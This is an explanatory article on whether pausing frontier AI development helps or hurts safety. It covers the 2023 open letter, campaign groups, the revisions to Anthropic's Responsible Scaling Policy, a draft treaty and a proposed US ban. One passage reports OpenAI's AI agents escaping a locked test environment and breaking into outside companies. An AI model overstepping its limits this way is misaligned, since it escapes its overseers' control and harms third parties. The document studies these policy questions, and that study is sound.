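# Would pausing AI development help or hurt safety? The dispute between campaign groups and AI developers

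## What a pause would mean and who is arguing over it

A pause in AI development would stop the training of AI models more capable than those already built, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. It would apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Campaign groups have asked for a pause since March 2023, and most want governments to impose it. Developers usually answered that a company that stopped alone would only lose its place to less careful rivals. In 2026 some of them moved partway toward the campaigners' position. On June 4 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first frontier developer to call for a worldwide pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies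 asked the US government to back international work on tools for slowing development. The companies use the word "pacing" to mean slowing capability gains so that safety work keeps up, without stopping training.

### The open letter of March 2023

The present argument began with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly.

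Developers and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, that would make any compliant system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also said governments should create new regulators, track large pools of computing power, establish liability for harm and fund safety research, among other measures. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, conceded that the governance work would take longer than six months and expressed hope that a pause would help gather the political will for it.

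The proposed pause applied only to making bigger models. Research in general could continue, as could the use of systems already on the market. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of making a model, the model learns from a very large body of data by predicting what comes next and adjusting after each error. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Campaigners aim at large training runs partly because so few companies can afford them. The Future of Life Institute also suggested measuring training runs by the total computation they use, which most researchers accepted at the time as a fair proxy for how powerful the resulting model would be.

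By early May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bengio and Russell had advised on the text, but the other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. Staff had to remove some fake names from the early list. The institute's published sample of prominent signatories includes three research scientists from DeepMind and nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

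No leading developer paused. A year later, Aguirre (2024) counted more than 30,000 signatures in *The Pause Letter* and wrote of the companies that "if anything they have sped up". Anthony Aguirre is the institute's executive director and not a neutral judge, but nobody disputes that the leading developers did not pause. Dawn noted that Musk signed the letter and then founded an AI company, xAI.

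### Why stopping alone looks costly

Suppose two companies must each choose whether to pause AI development or continue it. If both pause, the world is safer and neither falls behind. If only one pauses, its rival takes the customers and the lead (the time a competitor would need to match the most advanced developer's current capability) and builds the dangerous model anyway. Each company therefore does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue even though both would have preferred a joint pause. This is a collective action problem, and its two-player form is called the prisoner's dilemma. Axios used that name for the AI companies' situation in July 2026.

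The reasoning depends on how the players rank the outcomes, though. Continuing while a rival pauses is attractive only if winning is worth something, and Future of Life Institute staff denied that in 2023, writing that nobody "wins" by developing systems that may prove uncontrollable. A company that believed this would have no reason to cheat on a joint pause and would need only some assurance that the others were complying. A company that thinks the danger is modest, or that a rival's victory would be worse than the danger, faces the full dilemma.

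Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors that then help build the next ones, makes this dispute more urgent. In the extreme case, no people are involved. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. Writing code is only part of research, so the 80% figure does not measure how much of the whole process is automated. But if each generation of models shortens the work on the next, a lead of a few months becomes more valuable, stopping alone means giving up more, and less time remains to arrange a joint stop.

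### Who stops, what stops and when it ends

People who argue about "a pause" often have different proposals in mind. *What's in a Pause?*, a contribution to a 2023 online debate among people worried about AI, argued that most of the discussion lacked the details on which the answer depended. *Pause For Thought*, a survey of that debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguished a simple pause of about six months from a "surgical" pause, timed so that safety researchers have advanced models to study, and a "regulatory" pause, which comes with a plan for using the time politically. Most of the confusion since then has been over who stops, what they stop doing, and when they may start again.

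In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops while its rivals continue. OpenAI has already done this. In July 2026 it revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. In a coordinated pause, several developers or countries stop together, each on condition that the others do too. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants both. It urges the United States, or even California alone, to stop now. But it admits that no country will give up its advantage for long by itself, and it asks for a treaty among all UN members, with an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to approve large training runs.

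The two are easily mixed up, as happened in the summer of 2026. In August Sanders (2026), the US senator from Vermont, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and told them to pause. He wrote that their own scientists had just called for "a pause button". In their July statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the scientists had instead asked for tools to slow the whole frontier, arguing that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Sanders had stronger support in the promises he quoted from the three companies, made in 2023 and 2025, to stop if their models became too dangerous. As he quotes them, none of those promises depended on what rivals did.

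Most campaigners who call for a pause mean a pause in training. PauseAI's 2024 proposal would cover any general model that has more than a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers), took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or is expected by its makers to outperform GPT-4. Every frontier model of 2026 far exceeds GPT-4, so the same wording would now stop much more than it would have in 2023.

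Governments have so far found it easier to stop releases than to restrict training. Fortune (2026) reported that US export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks in the summer of 2026, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Those measures restricted access to finished models but did not limit training. They would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside companies and can use unreleased models. A rule aimed at that would have to restrict the use of AI in AI research, perhaps through a fixed waiting period after training during which a developer may not use a new model to improve its successors.

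PauseAI's proposal exempts narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, but outsiders tend to see calls for a pause as opposition to AI as such. In November 2025, the newsletter Transformer used the label "anti-AI" in *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Supporters of PauseAI objected, and one wrote that they oppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people at almost any task. The newsletter then added a clarification.

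The 2023 letter set a minimum length for its pause. PauseAI wants a pause that lasts until developers know how to build such systems safely and can keep them under democratic control. The group requires democratic control as well as safety because it believes a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, is too powerful for any one company or country to control. PauseAI also accepts that the safety problem may have no solution, in which case the pause would never end. That brings its position close to that of Stop AI, a more radical group that wants governments to ban AGI permanently.

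Whether an argument for a pause holds up depends on how the pause would end. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute's staff were asked whether a pause would let other countries catch up, and they answered that six months was too short for that. This was a reasonable answer for a six-month pause, but it doesn't support a pause of unknown length. A critic who raises the same worry against PauseAI has not yet had a reply.

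There is also confusion about when a pause would begin. The Internet Governance Project (IGP), a research group, treated Anthropic's June 2026 proposal as a revival of the 2023 letter and argued that governments would never keep to a moratorium. Anthropic had asked for "the option to slow or temporarily pause", to be available if needed. IGP's objection still has force, since an option that nobody could enforce is not worth much, but it concerns how a pause would work and leaves open whether anyone should stop now.

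### The campaigners

PauseAI took its idea from the 2023 letter. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht that May, and PauseAI's *About Us* lists protests in thirteen countries a year later. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, a separate organization. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, two activists who wanted to break the law in protest, started Stop AI in 2024. "I kicked them out", Elmore told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Stop AI's members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. The group says it removed both founders in 2025 and remains nonviolent.

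The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 letter, is a think tank that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014. It also funds other campaign groups. Goldman calls it PauseAI's largest single funder, and Encode AI lists it as a supporter, so the groups are less independent of one another than their number suggests.

ControlAI lobbies legislators for a global ban on superintelligence and holds no demonstrations. Its *2025 Impact report* claims briefings with more than 200 parliamentarians and a coalition of over 110 British lawmakers. On the page about its American work, ControlAI declines to support moratoriums on data centers because it thinks such moratoriums do nothing about the risk of extinction.

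The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, is the oldest of the groups, and its position has changed the most. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky then came to think that such a system might not share human values, and the institute spent most of the next two decades on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. MIRI says this work failed, and it now wants all AI development to stop until someone solves alignment.

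Encode AI fits awkwardly among these groups because it calls itself "pro-human pro-AI" and campaigns for laws on transparency and audits, including those that California, New York and Illinois have passed for frontier developers. It is included here because it helped organize the July 2026 employee statement, as The Decoder reported.

### The developers

The American developers that matter most here are Anthropic; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models; Meta; and SpaceXAI, the successor to Musk's xAI. They do not all agree. Mowshowitz saw a breakdown by company of signatures on the employee statement, with 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and DeepMind. A substantial number came from Meta, and he found SpaceXAI conspicuously missing.

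The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports its latest marks. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta placed fourth, and xAI failed. The institute is a party to the dispute, which is a reason to trust its ranking of the companies more than the severity of its marks.

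DeepSeek, one of the Chinese laboratories, failed as well. In the American debate, these laboratories come up mostly as rivals that would gain if everyone else stopped. Several of them publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. US companies and officials worry that those models are closing the gap with their own. Open-weight models also complicate any pause, because once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall the copies under a later agreement.

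## The developers' case against pausing alone

The leading developers kept building AI systems after the 2023 letter. Anthropic came closest to a counterproposal. In September 2023, about when a six-month pause would have ended, it published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under it, Anthropic would keep building and would stop only if its models became dangerous faster than it could secure them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

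Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, helped develop the idea that year with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He wrote that he expected far more people to agree to a pause under set conditions than to an immediate one. A reader later quoted that passage to him in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

By early 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested, according to Semafor, that no single company could slow down unless regulators stepped in. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published a long essay on AI's dangers in January. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that the essay ruled out doing very much on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. On February 24 Anthropic removed the pause from its policy.

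### Why stopping alone could make things worse

The argument appears in compressed form in the introduction to version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what all the frontier developers do, so one company's good conduct cannot make the world safe.
2. A careful developer that stops while others continue loses its lead. It then loses revenue, access to the most advanced models for its safety research, and influence over rivals and lawmakers.
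3. The developers still at the frontier are those that did not stop, and the ones with the weakest protections now set the pace.
4. A pause by one careful company can therefore leave the world less safe than if that company had continued.

Anthropic itself mentions only the loss of safety research and of the chance to "advance the public benefit". Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and hire. He also thinks a company that has fallen behind has less standing to propose a truce, because the offer is most credible when it comes from the leader.

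A company that declines to build a dangerous model prevents very little if a rival builds the same thing a few months later. But the same reasoning applies to going ahead, because each developer that stays in the race adds its own models to the total risk and gives the others a reason to hurry.

How much a company would lose by pausing depends on how long it stops and how far ahead it is. A developer with a year's lead could stop for three months and still be in front. It could also go on selling and studying the models it had already trained. In 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep serving customers with existing models while it worked on the missing safeguards.

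The third step works only if the company that stops is more careful than the ones that don't. Any developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, nobody stops. Anthropic also admitted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", but called it likely enough to prepare for.

None of the four steps is an argument against a joint pause. If anything, they favor rules that bind everyone. Anthropic reaches the same conclusion in version 3.0, writing that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to oversee all relevant developers and judge whether each has made an adequate case that its systems are safe.

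### Race to the top

A company that worries about AI needs a reason to be at the frontier in the first place, as well as a reason not to stop alone. Anthropic's reason for being there is what it calls a "race to the top". In a race to the bottom, each company skimps on safety because its rivals do. Anthropic hoped to use the same competitive pressure to get companies to copy each other's precautions instead.

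*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) starts from the view that the probability of disaster depends on how people build AI. On this view, a company that builds carefully and gets others to do the same can leave the world safer than if the company had never existed. Amodei had argued in September against staying out of AI development, because doing so would deprive people of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He denies that a race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

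Most of Amodei's evidence comes from hiring. When a candidate picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media. Published safety techniques can also spread, since any company is free to adopt them.

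The practices that spread this way are presumably those that rivals can adopt without losing much. A company that copies a filter for dangerous requests gives up a little money and speed, but copying a pause would mean giving up what it was competing for. The race to the top could therefore work as Amodei describes without ever leading a company to stop.

Amodei believes the effect is stronger when the careful company is in the lead, because a leader can push the others harder to improve. He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent when the careful company is behind. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

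Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by racing to the frontier to set an example, Anthropic draws other companies into two races, one toward better practices and one toward superintelligence. He thinks that might be a good trade if the best practices were good enough, but he considers Anthropic's "still woefully inadequate". He also argues that if a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei allows, it has less reason to be first. He likes the hiring story but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite whatever practice they think will please the company, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts people.

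Amodei answers the charge of speeding up the race mainly by pointing to Anthropic's record. He writes that the company has spent six years trying to manage this tension, has surely made many mistakes, and has often given up revenue or a good part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices but says that at other times it doesn't. The record can't show whether Anthropic has made AI safer on balance, because that depends on how fast and how carefully the other companies would have moved without it, and neither man offers an estimate of that.

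### The pause Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's policy is the best test of whether a company can bind itself to stop. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each of which matched a degree of danger with a set of precautions. The levels were loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. ASL-3 would cover any model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic had to have protections against theft in place before training such a model. It could release the model only after showing that expert testers could not get seriously dangerous help from it.

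The promise to pause followed from this scheme. Staff were to test a model for warning signs every three months and after every fourfold increase in its "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as computing power. Anthropic meant the tests to trigger early, at about a sixth of the effective compute that would make a model dangerous. If a test triggered and the next level's security was not ready, training would stop. It could resume once the security was in place, or if a closer look showed the test had been too cautious. If a model had already passed the danger point, Anthropic would lock down access to its weights and consider deleting them.

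Anthropic also measured the danger of its models against a world without other companies' advanced AI. It explained in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from its own language models would not be acceptable just because rivals' models posed one too, since it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

In 2026 Anthropic used the same worry to support nearly the opposite rule. Version 3.0 criticizes the earlier approach for aiming at acceptable risk from Anthropic's own models "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic judged its responsibility in 2023 by how much danger its models created, and in 2026 by how much difference its stopping would make, which shrinks as rivals become more reckless.

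### How the exception grew

The 2023 policy had one narrow exception. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI would help in the defense. It would do so only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), came out in October 2024. It opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic still promised to pause training if a new model was as capable as one whose required security was not yet in place, and it planned to prepare its staff and other stakeholders for that possibility. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the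 last version before the rewrite, kept the opening pledge word for word.

The exception for rogue states, however, had widened to cover any careless competitor. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces the change. From version 2 on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that, from that version on, all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle.

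METR had recommended such a clause in 2023, but according to the passage Karnofsky quotes, a company that invoked it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its work was no longer safe.

Few people seem to have read the policy with the exception in mind. One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. The employees contrasted the RSP with vaguer assurances that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward, and urged the commenter to hold the company to the policy. This is one person's account of private conversations, but Karnofsky also grants that people easily got this impression, and he holds Anthropic responsible.

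### Why version 3.0 dropped the promise

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, alone and at what it considered a reasonable cost. It expected the next levels to be harder to meet this way, and gave three reasons for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy before reaching them.

One was that danger had turned out to be hard to demonstrate. Anthropic had hoped that it would be clear when a model crossed a threshold, and that it could use this evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act together. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk of their helping to make a weapon was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so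 long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

Another reason was that governments had moved slowly and shifted their attention toward competitiveness and economic growth. Efforts on AI safety had made little progress in Washington.

The remaining reason was that one company might not be able to build some of the later safeguards on its own. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND said that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

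These are good reasons to think that a pause by Anthropic would have been long, expensive and hard to explain to outsiders, but they do not show that it would have made the world less safe. To show that, Anthropic still needs the four-step argument, including its doubtful assumption about which developers are careful.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to the ASL-3 protections on its own, but security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves, which it had once planned to reach by itself, is now a recommendation for the industry. In place of the pause, Anthropic promises to publish a nonbinding roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months.

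The reports also replace the old exception. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, and goes ahead partly because rivals would create that risk anyway, it must explain in the report how its models and safeguards compare with those rivals'. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

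### When Anthropic would still delay

Appendix A of version 3.0 still contains a conditional duty to delay. Two of its three scenarios concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI. For now, Anthropic tests for this capability only in AI research, where the threshold is a model that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

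| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Produce a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and release as needed until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
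| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge, and delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

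The appendix requires nothing of Anthropic in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the case the whole argument is about. Anthropic would have neither a clear lead nor evidence that everyone else was being safe, so it could continue.

The first duty also weakens as Anthropic fulfills it, because delaying uses up the lead that made the delay obligatory. That makes sense if the purpose is to use a lead for safety work without ever falling behind. But it limits any delay to the length of the lead, whether or not the safety work is finished.

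Both duties depend on knowing what happens inside other companies. Karnofsky, who led the drafting, says this is very hard to find out, especially for models that a competitor is still training or using only internally. He describes the appendix as a signal of intentions and expects it to do little good or harm as written. But he thinks such commitments could do a lot to prevent a race to the bottom if every relevant company took the same approach.

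In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic, 2026). The appendix on competitors was still in version 3.4, in July.

### Karnofsky's defense

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, briefly explained the company's reasoning to TIME. He said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. Karnofsky's defense is much longer and does not rest mainly on competitors. He is married to Anthropic's president and has a stake in the company, but he concedes more than the company does in its official statements.

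He says a voluntary pause was never a central goal of policies like the RSP. They were meant to push companies to work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He thinks their record on safeguards is mixed. He counts the work against "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules, as a partial success. Protecting Claude from them required work from many departments with other priorities, and the RSP made it a declared goal that managers had to respect. He is less sure about the policy's effect on security. It pushed Anthropic to build up its defenses, but he worries that the focus on theft of model weights drew effort away from more ordinary protections.

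People understood the higher levels to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky knew of no plausible way to be ready in time except to pause, perhaps for years, or to restrict the company's models so tightly that the effect would be much the same. The goal was so distant that it stopped motivating anyone. The policy would also require a very damaging pause if staff declared that a model had crossed the line, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not, though he does not think Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls.

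A rule that penalizes a developer for admitting danger gives it a reason not to look hard for danger. This is a serious problem for any company that polices itself, and Karnofsky saw it as an insider. One remedy is to drop the penalty. Another would have been to let someone outside the company decide when a model had crossed the danger threshold. Version 3.0 takes a small step toward this by introducing outside reviewers, but it requires them only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information.

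Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would alarm anyone. He expects outsiders to treat it as a false alarm during the long period when a company can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous. Anthropic would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and the pause would encourage its rivals. For the same reason, he saw little point in keeping the old promise and openly invoking its exception when the time came. He expected that nobody would worry or act, and that other developers would learn they could drop such commitments once they became inconvenient.

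Karnofsky disagrees on one important point with Anthropic's official account, which describes a collective action problem. He writes that the present situation does not fit the prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the frontier would see another company's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If he is right, some companies don't want to stop even jointly, so trust would not get them to stop and someone would have to force them. He declines to name these companies, so readers cannot check the claim.

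He thinks a pause by Anthropic alone could be right in some future circumstances, and he has written a private document about what those might be. He won't turn the document into a commitment because whether to pause would depend on the politics of the moment and on what evidence people would find convincing, and he has little confidence that anyone can write those conditions down in advance. He also does not believe that any frontier company will pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this one.

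### What critics made of the change

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0. They worried most that Anthropic would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that had publicly promised to stop would have damaged its reputation, and perhaps faced regulatory consequences, if it went ahead without adequate safeguards. A pause would also have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have spurred others to act. They don't expect a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release to have the same effect. Their view of a pause contradicts Karnofsky's prediction that it would look like crying wolf. No frontier company had stopped under such a policy, so neither side could cite an example.

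They also object that companies that modeled their own frameworks on the RSP may weaken those frameworks without adding anything in return. They argue that Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on rivals, such as a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals. They add that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports.

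They came to a more favorable view on closer study, mostly by comparing Anthropic's three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something in exchange. They prefer the last option because they would rather have a company be honest about its constraints than retain a commitment it won't follow. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. They welcome the Risk Reports for covering some models that Anthropic uses internally and has not released. In the reports, Anthropic also explains why it decided to proceed, which no other frontier developer was doing in a structured way.

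Their verdict depends heavily on the judgment that Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway. If that is correct, little was lost in February 2026 beyond the false impression that it would. It also means that for more than two years, informed observers did not expect the company to keep the best-known voluntary promise to pause.

People who had relied on the promise were more upset. One LessWrong commenter wrote that the change broke a meaningful promise and that some people had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when the company made the commitments, so he may not be the best placed to know.

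Anthropic's most telling critics accept its reasoning but ask why the company did not act on it. If no developer can safely stop alone, only rules for everyone will work, and Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic should have pressed for them much harder. Karnofsky treats the lack of political will as a disappointing fact about the world. Another commenter objected that frontier developers help create or destroy that will, and that Amodei had spent years telling people a pause was not worth considering. The commenter wanted Anthropic to announce loudly that competition was forcing it to give up things that matter for human survival. Karnofsky agrees that society cannot leave the matter to the companies. When a reader asked what Anthropic was doing about that, a defender pointed to version 3.0 itself, in which the company sets out what the whole industry would have to do and seeks outside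 reviewers to judge its case for safety in public.

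## The campaigners' case for a halt

If no developer can safely stop alone, someone has to stop them all at once. Most campaign groups want governments to do it, but their proposals are quite different. Some would start with a national law, others think only a treaty would work, and they disagree about what to ban.

### What each group wants banned

PauseAI has had to update its demand as AI has advanced, and in February 2025 it changed its headline to refer to "the most powerful general AI systems" instead of making a comparison with GPT-4. The group still wants an immediate pause in the United States, followed by a treaty. Its proposed agency would approve the release of models as well as their training.

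PauseAI also expects a pause to get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. The group thinks people may eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. Governments could not prevent that by watching data centers, so PauseAI wants them to consider limiting the publication of more efficient training methods, and even limiting improvements in computer chips.

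In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement sets no technical threshold and does not specify who would enforce the ban or whether one country should go first.

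Its vagueness helped it attract very different signatories. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, counted more than 50,000, including five Nobel laureates and major political figures from the left and right. A signature doesn't show whether the person would support an American ban while Chinese companies carried on.

ControlAI wants legislators at home to introduce a "surgical" bill to regulate frontier AI, and its lawyers have written a full draft and presented it to the British prime minister's office. Its *Campaign Statement* also calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, which it defines by the harm such systems could do: compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upset international stability.

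### A draft treaty

Four researchers at MIRI have worked out in detail what a global halt would involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would limit the total number of arithmetic operations anyone may use to train a model.

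| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only methods on an approved list, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Above 10^23, when further training an existing model | Banned |

The main limit is a tenth of the one in PauseAI's 2024 proposal, and some 2025 models had already exceeded it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose, because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous and too high a limit could be disastrous. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

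Governments would also have to find the world's AI chips and bring them under supervision. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A secret training run on 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the main limit of 10^24 operations, even at full theoretical speed. But the same chips could reach the 10^23 limit on further training of existing models in about ten weeks.

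The draft's most unusual provision restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They include it because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and the number of operations needed has historically fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take fewer than 10^24 in a little over two years, and developers could then train it legally. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

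The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions. Countries that refused to join would face controls on chip exports and perhaps sanctions. If one of them still tried to build superintelligence, coalition members could escalate to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt it, and the draft leaves open how far they might go.

The halt could last for decades. One possible condition for lifting it is that alignment researchers have a several-year record of solving the problems they take on. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would sacrifice useful technology, give up the American lead, create some openings for authoritarian abuse and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also concede that governments don't yet want such an agreement, and describe a staged version that starts with confidence-building and transparency. In a talk on the proposal, *What Would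 it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher acknowledged that inspectors would have trouble telling harmless AI work from dangerous work.

### The Sanders bill

The demand for a halt reached the U.S. Congress on September 23, 2026, when Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

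The ban would be permanent. The bill also includes a temporary pause on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. After that, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would have to submit their plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, which Bernie Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, compared to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the office called the "corporate death penalty".

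The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI, so the permanent ban could have reached a product already on sale. When they introduced the bill, the definition covered AI that exceeds people in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the press release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

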